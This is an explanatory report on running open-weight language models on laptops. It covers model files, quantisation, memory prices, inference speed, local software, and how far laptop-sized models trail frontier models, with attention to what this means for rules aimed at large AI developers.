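# Low-cost AI on laptops: how it works, who can use it and what it means for rules aimed at large developers

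## Models, weights and the four places a model can run

A local AI model runs entirely on the user's own machine. Before 2023, people using a large language model, the kind of AI that writes text and computer code, nearly always had to send their requests to a company's data centre. By August 2026, a good laptop with no internet connection could run a model that writes working software and interprets photographs. The model is free to download, and one person can adapt it to a narrow task with a fairly small dataset.

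This matters to governments because much of the new law on advanced AI places duties on frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models. Unlike a person with a downloaded model, these companies have offices, data centres and staff who can answer a regulator's questions.

### What the file contains

A model is stored as a file of numbers. Each number, called a parameter or weight, sets how strongly one part of a large network of simple calculations affects another. In August 2026, Qwen, a research lab of the Chinese company Alibaba, released a laptop-sized model called Qwen3.8 27B. It has 27 billion weights in 64 layers.

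The network processes text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of longer ones. English prose averages about four tokens for every three words. Qwen3.8 27B has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. Its context, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is 262,144 tokens, or roughly two novels.

Training sets the weights. A computer feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Meta trained the largest of its 2023 LLaMA models, which had 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about three weeks on 2,048 data-centre chips.

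Engineers measure the computation used in training in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so the LLaMA run took 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Legislators use the same measure when they set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.

Running a trained model is called inference, and it takes far less computation than training. The weights stay fixed, and each new token takes about two FLOP per parameter, or some 54 billion for Qwen3.8 27B. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, tried the model on an Apple laptop and a small Nvidia desktop machine, and reports one answer of 3,715 tokens in 137 seconds, about 27 tokens a second. Laptops can therefore run models that only a data centre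 could have trained. A high-end laptop performs a few tens of trillions of operations a second, so it would need several centuries to repeat the LLaMA training run.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In March 2023 a group at Stanford University fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 instructions with answers, which turned a model that only continued text into one that followed requests. An OpenAI model had written the answers, so the project was an early case of distillation, the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper method of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Fine-tuning can also be a large industrial project. The Chinese company Z.ai made its flagship GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, solely by fine-tuning the previous version,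 according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### Who holds the weights

Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. Most people get them from a model host, a website such as Hugging Face that stores models for others to download. Willison's copy of Qwen3.8 27B was a 17 GB file, and the model's Apache 2 licence permits commercial use and modification. Developers seldom release the training data with the weights. Z.ai, for instance, has not disclosed what it trained GLM-5.3 on.

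A hosted model stays on a company's servers. The user sends text over the internet and gets text back, and the company can log the request, refuse it, close the account or withdraw the model. These powers are part of the model's safeguards, the measures that make it refuse harmful requests or that detect and block them.

GLM-5.3 shows why the location of a model's weights matters. Its training made it unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for such work, and both companies can tighten that rule at any time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai instead planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights after about two weeks of safety evaluation with selected partners. A developer cannot recall copies of weights it has published.

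An open-weight model may run on someone else's computers. After running the small Qwen on his own hardware, Willison sent the same prompt to a version with 2.4 trillion parameters through OpenRouter, an online service that forwards requests to companies running the models. Alibaba had published those weights too, but few people own a machine that could hold them.

The models described so far are general, meaning the same weights can draft a letter, translate it and write a program. A specialised model does one narrow task. For example, OpenAI's Whisper, from 2022, turns recorded speech into text. Its smallest version has 39 million parameters, about one seven-hundredth as many as Qwen3.8 27B. Developers either train a specialised model from scratch on one kind of data or fine-tune a general one. Because its task is narrow, a specialised model can be tiny and still very good at it, so size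 and training compute are poor guides to what it can do.

### From a leaked file to a laptop model

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and from then on anyone could get them without Meta's permission. On 10 March the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran the smallest LLaMA on an Apple laptop. It relied on quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model takes less memory. Within days hobbyists had the same model working, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a credit card.

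Developers soon began to publish weights on purpose and on easier terms. Meta allowed most commercial uses of Llama 2 in July 2023, and in September the French company Mistral released a model with 7 billion parameters under the Apache licence. *Local Models Within Reach*, by the developer msuiche (2026), reports that 7 billion was still the usual size for a useful local model in summer 2025, when such models had short contexts and their reasoning failed after two steps. By spring 2026 the usual size had grown to 26 billion parameters, as in Google's Gemma 4, or 35 billion, as in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The Qwen model is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its weights, in this case 3 billion, to produce each token. This is one practitioner's impression, and msuiche's software business benefits if companies run their own models, but the sizes of the releases support it.

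Qwen3.8 27B followed on 14 August 2026. With his laptop offline, Willison used a single prompt to have it build a working web page for drawing labelled boxes on photographs. He also found the default settings a bad fit for home use. One drawing of a pelican on a bicycle took 21 minutes because the model first produced 22,276 tokens of intermediate reasoning.

### What each setting costs

A machine's memory determines how large a model it can hold. With the common form of quantisation, which uses four bits per weight, a model needs roughly 0.6 GB for every billion parameters. Memory became very expensive in 2026.

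Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make almost all of the world's advanced memory, and they have shifted supply towards chips for AI. *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the chip's price set a record for nineteen months in a row and is more than double what it was a year earlier. *DDR5 laptop memory prices surge 6X in 12 months* (Morales, 2026) reports that the laptop maker Schenker spoke of a sixfold rise over twelve months and expects the shortage to last through 2027. Schenker was justifying its own price increases, but the market researcher IDC, cited in TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*, also puts the rise in memory costs at around 350%, so a factor of four or five is probably closer to the truth than a doubling. In spring 2026, msuiche mistakenly thought that memory prices were returning to normal.

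Laptop buyers felt this from the summer on. In March, Apple was still not charging more for memory (Gruber, 2026), but in late June it raised prices across most of its computers. A 16-inch MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory and 8 TB of storage cost $7,349 in March (9to5Mac, *With the latest chips, the MacBook Pro now maxes out at $7,349*) and $10,149 by July (Sohail, 2026, *An M5 Max MacBook Pro Price Observer Noticed That Apple Hiked*).

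Most people who want to run a model do not need 8 TB of storage. With 2 TB of storage and 128 GB of memory, the October 2026 version comes to $7,549, based on the prices in *How Much Would It Cost To Max Out The New OLED MacBook* (Adorno, 2026). MacRumors' *MacBook Pro* buying guide lists a MacBook Pro with 32 GB of memory, more than enough to hold Qwen3.8 27B, at $2,399. The price of a MacBook Air with 16 GB rose by $200 to $1,299, according to *This Is Probably Your Last Chance to Buy a Cheap MacBook*. The shortage has also kept laptops with only 8 GB on the market (James, 2026, *RAM prices are crazy high*), and those can hold only the smallest language models.

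A gaming desktop has its fastest memory on the graphics card. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top consumer card of its generation, has 32 GB. Its list price at launch in January 2025 was $1,999, not including the rest of the computer, and shops have often charged more. The card is faster than a laptop but has less memory than the most expensive laptops.

People who need more than that can rent a server from a cloud company by the hour. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips has 1,128 GB of memory on those chips, and cost very roughly $20 to $40 an hour in 2025. Users of a hosted service do not need to think about memory. Z.ai sells GLM-5.3 by subscription for $18 to $168 a month, or by volume at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens.

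| Setting | Price | Memory for the model | Largest model (parameters) | Outside company involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop | $1,299 | 16 GB | about 20 billion | none |
| High-end laptop | about $7,500 | 128 GB | about 160 billion | none |
| Gaming desktop | $1,999 for the card alone (2025 list price) | 32 GB | about 40 billion | none |
| Rented server, eight H200 chips | roughly $20–40 an hour (2025) | 1,128 GB | about 1.4 trillion | landlord can shut the server down |
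| Hosted service | $18–168 a month, or $4.40 per million output tokens | the company's concern | whatever the company runs, 2.8 trillion or more | company can read and refuse each request |

The model sizes are rough estimates based on four bits per weight, with a quarter of the memory left free for the operating system and the model's working data.

Running a model locally can cost more than paying a provider to run one. At Z.ai's rates, $7,549 buys about 1.7 billion tokens of output. At the speed Willison measured, the laptop would have to run continuously for two years to produce as many, using a much smaller model. But the laptop has other uses, and many people already own a suitable one. For them, each extra answer costs only electricity, and their data stays on the machine.

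None of these laptops can run the strongest open-weight models, although anyone can download them for free. Z.ai has published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a 320-billion-parameter model that is smaller than its flagship, GLM-5.3. At four bits per weight, Flash needs about 190 GB, about 1.5 times the memory of the best-equipped MacBook Pro. The full GLM-5.3 would need about 450 GB. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is by far the largest open-weight model, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). It would need about 1,700 GB, more than the rented server in the table has.

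Claims about cheap AI often leave out which machine they apply to. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the company's 816-billion-parameter model, Muse Spark Open, "runs great on new Mac Studios", Apple's desktop workstations. A Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory costs at least $22,299, up from $9,499 in March 2025, and Apple's own machine-learning team says the model does not fit on one. It needs two, which cost about $44,600, or four with 256 GB each, which TechRadar found to be cheaper. A well-funded laboratory can afford that, but a student with a MacBook Air who wants a model of this size has to rent a server or use a hosted service, and in both cases a company can close the student's account.

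## How a model with billions of parameters runs on a laptop

A laptop has to hold a model's weights in memory and read them again for every token it produces. The amount of memory limits which models the laptop can run, and the memory's bandwidth, the rate at which data can be read from it, limits how quickly they answer.

A laptop's speed at running a large model usually depends on how fast it can read data from memory, rather than how fast it can calculate. In *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured a MacBook Pro with Apple's M4 Max chip performing about 14 trillion operations and copying 380 GB of data a second. Qwen3.8 27B takes up 17.6 GB at four bits per weight. To generate each token at those rates, the laptop needs about 46 milliseconds to read the weights and only 4 milliseconds to do the 54 billion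 operations, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for data.

### How big the file is

A model's size follows from a short formula:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each. At that precision, 27 billion weights take up 27 × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 GB, too much for most laptops. The table compares sizes calculated with this formula to the file sizes in *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF*, a set of files that people downloaded about 55,000 times in a month. Its publisher, bartowski, is a pseudonymous Hugging Face contributor who converts new models for use on home computers.

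| Nominal bits per weight | Size by the formula | Published files | Real average bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 GB | 54.7 GB | 16 |
| 8 | 27 GB | 29.1 GB | 8.5 |
| 4 | 13.5 GB | 16.4 to 17.8 GB | 4.8 to 5.2 |
| 2 | 6.8 GB | 9.4 to 11.8 GB | 2.7 to 3.5 |

The 16-bit file is slightly larger than the estimate because the model actually has 27.3 billion weights. Compressed files also contain scales, the extra numbers needed to undo the compression, which add about half a bit per weight. With 8.5 bits the formula gives 29.0 GB, almost exactly the published size. The smaller files exceed their estimates by more because the conversion program keeps some sensitive parts of the model at higher precision, such as the table that turns tokens into numbers. A file labelled "2-bit" may therefore average three bits per weight.

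The conversation and the operating system need memory too. Unsloth, a company that publishes its own compressed files, says in its guide *Qwen3.8* that a 4-bit version of this model needs 16 to 19 GB in total, and it recommends a Mac with 24 GB. A 2-bit version needs 9 to 11 GB, so only that version fits in the memory of an ordinary 16 GB laptop.

### Quantisation on a block of eight weights

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values and a 4-bit number only 16. Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. Suppose a block contains these eight weights:

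| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.30 | −0.03 |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.21 | −2.1 | −2 | −0.20 | −0.01 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| −0.56 | −5.6 | −6 | −0.60 | 0.04 |
| 0.29 | 2.9 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.01 |

The program first finds the scale, the gap between neighbouring values. Four bits can represent the integers from −8 to 7. The largest weight is 0.70, and 0.70 ÷ 7 gives a scale of 0.10. The program then divides every weight by 0.10, rounds to the nearest integer, and stores the eight integers and the scale. When the model runs, it multiplies each integer by the scale to approximate the original weight. The errors average about 0.02, and none can exceed 0.05, half the scale.

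Two bits can represent only −2, −1, 0 and 1. The scale for the same block becomes 0.70, six of the eight weights become zero, and the average error rises to 0.15. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the general rule that each bit removed roughly doubles the typical error. When few bits are left, the increase is somewhat larger.

A single large weight can make the other weights in its block much less precise. If the 0.70 were 7.0, the scale would be 1.0 and six of the other seven weights would round to zero. This is why the simpler formats in llama.cpp, the program that first brought LLaMA to laptops, give every 32 weights their own scale. Each scale takes 16 bits, which adds the extra half bit per weight in the file sizes. Newer formats group 256 weights into a larger block and compress the scales as well.

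Knowing which weights matter most also helps. Bartowski ran about 300,000 tokens of sample text through Qwen3.8 27B and recorded how strongly different parts of the network responded. The conversion program used this record to keep rounding errors small in the most important weights.

Compressing a model from 16 bits per parameter to about four lowers its scores surprisingly little. Kurt tested 13 compressed versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta on five benchmarks. The 16-bit original averaged 69.5 points, a common 4-bit version 69.2 and the smallest 3-bit version 65.5. Scores fell most on school mathematics problems, from 77.6 to 68.3 at three bits, and barely changed on a test of common sense. Some 5-bit versions scored slightly above the original, which Kurt treats as probable noise.

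Rounding to two bits makes a model noticeably less accurate. *Unfolding the Leech Lattice* (2026) compared versions of one model on the same 2,280 exam questions. The 4-bit version lost 0.27 points, within the margin of error, and the 2-bit version lost 14.7. The 2-bit version did no better than guessing in abstract algebra and accounting but still scored at least 80% in European history. Its compressed file was under 2 GB, so the model was small, and larger models generally tolerate rounding better.

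The same unevenness appears in a bigger model. TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026) tested a nominally 1-bit version of Qwen3.8 27B, a 6.7 GB file, on a desktop Mac. The model correctly explained why Canberra is Australia's capital. For a simple command-line task, it produced a working command, then spent 400 tokens on alternatives without reaching a final answer. This was one person's informal test, but a user who checked only a few facts would easily have missed the problem.

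### Fitting 284 billion parameters into a laptop

Some models still work when most of their weights are stored at very low precision. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, has 284 billion parameters. At four bits each, they would need at least 142 GB of memory, more than the best-equipped MacBook Pro has. But the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, known online as antirez, made a version that runs on a laptop with 128 GB of memory.

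DeepSeek V4 Flash is a mixture-of-experts model. According to Atomic Chat's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 GGUF*, it has 43 layers, each with 256 small sub-networks called routed experts. For every token, a component called the router scores the experts in a layer and sends the token to six of them. One further expert, the shared expert, processes every token. The experts come to specialise during training, without anyone assigning them subjects. The model uses about 13 billion of its weights for each token.

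The routed experts make up 96% of the model, according to Unsloth. Sanfilippo compressed them to a little over two bits per weight. He kept the shared experts and the attention layers, which relate each token to the earlier text, at eight bits, and the router at 16. nsd12's *deepseek v4 gguf* republishes the reasoning that each routed expert handles only a small share of the tokens, so errors there do less harm on average than errors in parts that process every token.

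The resulting file averages 2.4 bits per weight. andreaborio's *DeepSeek V4 Flash DS4 GGUF* lists its exact size as 86,720,111,488 bytes, or 86.7 GB. The 80.8 GB often quoted is in gibibytes, which are about 7% larger than gigabytes. localmodel.run's *Can I run gpt-oss 120B on Apple M4 Max (128GB)?* puts the memory available to a model on a 128 GB Mac at about 96 GB, so the file fits, though without much to spare.

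A laptop with 64 GB of memory can run the file by fetching experts from its solid-state drive as it needs them. Andreaborio reports 10 to 14 tokens a second in short tests on such a machine. A dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, would be very slow this way because the laptop would have to read nearly the whole file from the drive each time.

Even with mixed precision, the compressed version makes more errors on complex tasks than the full one, according to 42ailab's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*. 42ailab sells an app for running the compressed version, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem. Published benchmark scores usually describe the full version, so they somewhat overstate how well the laptop copy performs.

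### How fast it can run

Because the laptop reads every active weight once per token, its memory sets a speed ceiling:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Apple's M4 Max has a memory bandwidth of 546 GB a second. *Native LLM and MLLM Inference at Scale on Apple Silicon* (2026) explains that the chip's main processor and graphics processor share one pool of memory, so neither has to copy the weights from the other. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, reads about 4,800 GB a second, nearly nine times as much, so the paper overstates the M4 Max's bandwidth when it calls it comparable to that of high-end data-centre chips.

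A dense 70-billion-parameter model at four bits takes up about 40 GB. With memory bandwidth of 546 GB a second, the most a laptop could generate is 546 ÷ 40, or just under 14 tokens a second. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article, gives 8 to 12 in practice. That is fast enough for a chat but slow for a program that has to work through thousands of tokens.

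Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the laptop has less data to read. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI trained it to work with its experts stored at 4.25 bits per weight. The laptop must still hold the whole file, about 63 GB in the version that Mac users commonly run, but it reads only about 3.5 GB per token, which limits its speed to around 155 tokens a second. This estimate allows for the active weights outside the experts, which usually take up eight bits or more each. If all the active weights took 4.25 bits, the laptop would read 2.7 GB per token and the limit would be about 200 tokens a second.

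Measured speed is about half that. One user's test in oMLX's *gpt-oss-120b-MXFP4-Q8*, a collection of results from people who run models on Macs, reached 75 tokens a second on an M4 Max with a short prompt. That is still several times faster than the dense model, which has fewer total parameters.

| Model | Machine | Read per token | Ceiling, tokens/s | Measured, tokens/s | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
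| Dense 70B, 4-bit | M4 Max | 40 GB | 14 | 8 to 12 | Hugging Face |
| Qwen3.8 27B, 8-bit | M4 Max laptop | 29.0 GB | 19 | 14.9 | Qiu and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8 27B, 4-bit | M4 Max laptop | 17.6 GB | 31 | 20.5 | Qiu and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8 27B, 2-bit | M4 Max laptop | 9.8 GB | 56 | 24.1 | Qiu and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8 27B, 3-bit | Desktop, RTX 5080 | 13.1 GB | 73 | 56.2 | Qiu and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120B | M4 Max | about 3.5 GB | 155 | 75 | oMLX |

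Part of the gap arises because memory seldom reaches its advertised speed. Multiplying file size by the measured tokens per second shows that the laptop read the 8-bit Qwen at about 430 GB a second, roughly four-fifths of the specification. Unpacking the compressed weights also takes time, and at low precision this becomes the main limit. Going from four bits to two shrinks Qwen's file by 44% but makes the model only 17% faster. Someone with room for the 4-bit version therefore gains little by choosing a smaller one.

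How much quantisation speeds up a model also depends on the chip. In *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026), going from eight bits to four made a small mixture-of-experts model 64% faster on an M2 Pro but only 20% faster on an M3 Ultra, which has much faster memory. Quantisation reduces the amount of data the chip has to read from memory, so laptops with slower memory benefit more from it.

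Fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time per token in gpt-oss-120B than in a dense model. At 75 tokens a second, each token takes 13 milliseconds, and reading 3.5 GB at a realistic 400 GB a second accounts for about 9. The other 4 or so are probably spent running the router and starting hundreds of small calculations. A delay of that length would add little to the 50 milliseconds a dense model spends on reading.

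The formula is a good guide to speed if it counts only active weights. Qiu and colleagues adjusted a version of it to each machine and used it to predict the speed of models they had held back for testing. On two Apple computers, counting only active weights instead of all weights cut the average error from 49% to 13% on one and from 55% to 14% on the other. On a desktop with an Nvidia card, the error was still 36%, although that test covered only two files.

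Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming desktops, reads about 1,800 GB a second from its memory. That raises the maximum speed of the 4-bit Qwen to about 100 tokens a second, but the card has too little memory for gpt-oss-120B. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* cautions against judging by file size alone, because the card also needs memory for the conversation and software can slow down good hardware.

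Two techniques produce more than one token from each pass over the weights. The first is to predict several tokens ahead, which Qwen3.8 27B does with a small extra layer. The full model then checks the predictions together and keeps only those that match its own output. The second technique is to serve several requests at once. On the M4 Max, oMLX lists 75 tokens a second for one request and a combined 152 for eight at once. Hosted services combine far more requests, which is one reason they can sell tokens for less than a laptop owner would pay to produce them.

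Reading a prompt is faster than writing an answer, because the laptop already has all the prompt's tokens and can process hundreds of them in one pass. The M4 Max laptop running the 4-bit Qwen read at 225 tokens a second, eleven times its writing speed. The processor limits reading speed, and quantisation barely increases it.

### Long conversations, heat and long reasoning

These speeds apply to short exchanges. To avoid recalculating the whole conversation for each new token, the program stores intermediate results for every earlier one, in what engineers call the key-value cache. For each token, a conventional model needs

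2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where the heads are the parts of a layer that look back at earlier text. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, 8 such heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number it uses about 0.33 MB per token. A full context of 131,072 tokens takes up 43 GB, more than the 4-bit weights.

Newer models save memory because many of their layers use only recent text or keep a fixed-size summary of earlier text. Qiu and colleagues found that treating all layers alike would overestimate the cache size of two of Google's Gemma 4 models by a factor of 11 to 14.

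Despite the saving in memory, the model still slows down as the context grows. On a newer M5 Max with 128 GB, oMLX lists gpt-oss-120B at 80 tokens a second after 1,000 tokens of context, 41 after 32,000 and 14 after 128,000. Memory use rose by less than 5 GB over that range, so reading the cache can explain only part of the drop. The rest presumably comes from how the software handles long texts. A user who pastes in a document that fills the context also waits about four minutes for the first word of the answer.

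Heat slows a laptop down as well. 42ailab measured DeepSeek V4 Flash at about 26 tokens a second on an M3 Max laptop, falling to about 15 under long continuous load. Sanfilippo wrote in the discussion *DeepSeek 4 Flash local inference engine for Metal* that his M3 Max laptop peaks at 50 watts while generating. The 16-inch MacBook Pro's battery holds about 100 watt-hours, enough for roughly two hours at that power. A user can ask occasional questions on battery, but a task that runs all afternoon needs a power socket.

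All of this matters more when a model reasons at length before answering. Qwen3.8 27B spent 21 minutes on Willison's pelican, and its reasoning was about seven times as long as the drawing. LM Studio, the app he was using, had a default context limit of 8,192 tokens, and the model used them all on reasoning, even for mundane requests, until he raised the limit. When asked to draw a circle, it reasoned for several minutes and returned an elaborate animation.

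With reasoning off, the pelican drawing took just over two minutes, but the bicycle frame came out the wrong shape. The model also has low and medium reasoning settings, and Willison recommends starting with low or none. A slower model can make up time by generating fewer tokens. TerminalBytes found that Qwen3.8 27B ran at half the speed of its predecessor on a desktop Mac but used about a third to a half as many tokens, so the two took almost the same time to answer.

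### The programs and the skill they require

An inference engine is a program that loads a model's weights and carries out the calculations. llama.cpp is the most widely used engine on home computers. It runs on Windows, Mac and Linux, with or without a graphics card, and reads models from GGUF files, which hold the weights and the details needed to run them. It can also quantise a model. Users install it with one typed command. It can then download a model and open a chat page in the browser.

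With Ollama, a single command, `ollama run gpt-oss:120b`, downloads the model if necessary and starts a conversation. LM Studio requires no typed commands. The user searches for a model in a desktop window, downloads it and starts to chat. Both programs can also make the model available to other software on the same machine, such as a coding assistant.

MLX is Apple's toolkit for developers to run and train models on its chips. Most people use it indirectly, through apps built on it. *Production-Grade Local LLM Inference on Apple Silicon* (2025) compared five options on Apple hardware and measured the highest speed with MLX, about 230 tokens a second in its set-up. A rival, MLC-LLM, was about 17% slower but produced its first token sooner for moderately long prompts.

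A user can therefore get a first answer without programming in perhaps half an hour, most of it spent downloading, but getting a good answer takes some knowledge. Bartowski offers Qwen3.8 27B in 27 versions with names such as Q4_K_M and IQ3_XXS. Bartowski advises users with a graphics card to pick a file one or two gigabytes smaller than the card's memory, and recommends Q4_K_M to anyone unsure. Hugging Face can also show which files fit a given machine. Users still need to know that a context limit or a reasoning setting exists before they can change it.

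New models cause the most trouble. When TerminalBytes tried Qwen3.8 27B, an older copy of llama.cpp failed to load it and reported an unknown model architecture. It took 20 minutes to find that the program needed an update. The model did load in Ollama, but it ran at 14 tokens a second, while the previous Qwen, with a file of the same size, managed nearly 29. TerminalBytes attributes the gap to software that did not yet fully support the new design and expects it to narrow. Someone who tried the model in its first weeks could easily have blamed the laptop instead.

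## How capable laptop models are and how far they trail the frontier

Capability lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of performance and a cheaper class of model reaching the same level. Since 2025, the best models that fit on a good laptop have trailed the frontier by roughly six months to a year on widely used tests. The lag is probably longer on real work, especially long tasks that a model must complete without help.

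### Models that fit on one gaming card

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, measured how far models that run on a single gaming graphics card trail the frontier. It first calculated the largest model each card could hold at four bits per weight, with room for about 8,000 tokens of context. The limit was 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion for its successor, the RTX 5090. A laptop with 32 GB of memory holds about as much as the RTX 5090, so the results roughly apply to such laptops as well.

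For each of four measures, Epoch AI then fitted one trend line to the scores of the best small models and another to the best scores of any model, and averaged the time between the two lines. One of the measures, the Intelligence Index, is a combined score from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

| Measure | What it is based on | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a mix of tests | 6.3 months |
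| MMLU-Pro | exam questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. Seven months later, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74%.

LM Arena gives the longest lag, and it is the only one of the four without a fixed set of questions that developers can prepare for. Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. However, small models were also improving faster on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80 for frontier models.

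The assumption of 8,000 tokens favored the small models. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would expand the key-value cache from about 7 GB to 16 GB. An RTX 5090 would then have room for only about 25 billion parameters, too few for EXAONE 4.0. Many newer models have much smaller caches, so this matters less in late 2026 than it did then.

### Two years on the same laptop

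The community article on Hugging Face instead keeps the machine fixed, and tracks the highest-scoring open-weight model that could run on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory at five dates between May 2024 and May 2026. The model had to fit in memory at a usable level of quantisation and produce at least five tokens a second.

On version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, the scores of laptop models rose from 10 for Llama 3 70B to 33 for gpt-oss-120B in October 2025 and 47 for DeepSeek V4 Flash in May 2026. Apple did not raise the memory limit on its laptops in those two years, so nearly all of the gain came from better models and better compression. By May 2026, a large memory improved the score only slightly. Qwen3.6 27B, the predecessor of Qwen3.8 27B, takes up about 15 GB at four bits per parameter and scored 46, one point less than DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has ten times as many parameters.

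One flaw in the series is that its entry for March 2025 scores 14, although a model with a score of 16 had been available since the previous autumn. The article also overstates the overall rise by describing it as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. An index score is an average over a chosen set of tests, so a model that scores 47 is not 4.7 times as intelligent as one that scores 10.

A model's score on the Intelligence Index depends on which tests the index includes. In August 2026 Qwen3.8 27B scored 52, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, as Willison noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis then released version 5 of the index, which drops GPQA Diamond and adds harder tests of office work, programming and science. Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 on that version. The Hugging Face article's forecast of a score of about 75 by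 May 2027 will therefore be hard to check unless someone keeps running the old tests.

### How small a model can be for a given score

Another approach is to fix a score and measure how the model size needed to reach it changes over time. Puri (2026), of the research institute RAND, did this in *Small models, big threats*, using results for more than 5,000 models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard. Each model's score was its average on six tests, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA. For each date, Puri took all the models above a given score and recorded the size that a quarter of them fell below. For a score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year. A tenfold reduction would take a model from 70 billion parameters, which needs an expensive laptop, to 7 billion, which an ordinary laptop can run.

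Puri's January 2026 paper describes this period as the past year, but Epoch AI reports that Hugging Face closed the leaderboard in early 2025, so the data must mostly be from 2024. The best model on the leaderboard scored only 52%. The result also depends on which models people submitted, because many small fine-tuned models would lower the figure even without technical progress. But Puri found similar falls on each of the six tests separately, and newer scores suggest the same trend.

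### The newest scores

Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index for comparing models released years apart. It estimates test difficulty and model ability together, so a model does not lose points merely because newer tests are harder. The table gives scores from early December 2026. The small models' scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)* and, for the smallest, its *Vergleich sehr kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (≤4B)*. The score for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading hosted model, comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The last column assumes four bits per weight.

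| Model | Parameters | Progress Index | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | undisclosed | 368 | hosted service only |
| Qwen4 35B A3B | 35 billion | 300 | laptop with 32 GB |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion | 300 | laptop with 24 GB |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33 billion | 299 | laptop with 32 GB |
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | 15 billion | 264 | laptop with 16 GB |
| K2 Horizon 7B | 7 billion | 256 | laptop with 8 GB |
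| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 253 | laptop with 32 GB |
| K2 Horizon 3.7B | 3.7 billion | 242 | laptop with 8 GB |

Qwen3.8 27B ranks just behind the top three. On 20 November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranked it second, with 303 points to Nanbeige's 306. Nanbeige lost seven points between the two dates without any change to the model, presumably because Artificial Analysis updated its estimates. Differences of a few points therefore mean little. K2 Horizon 7B and Gemma 4 31B, for example, are about level, although Google's Gemma came out only in April and is more than four times as large.

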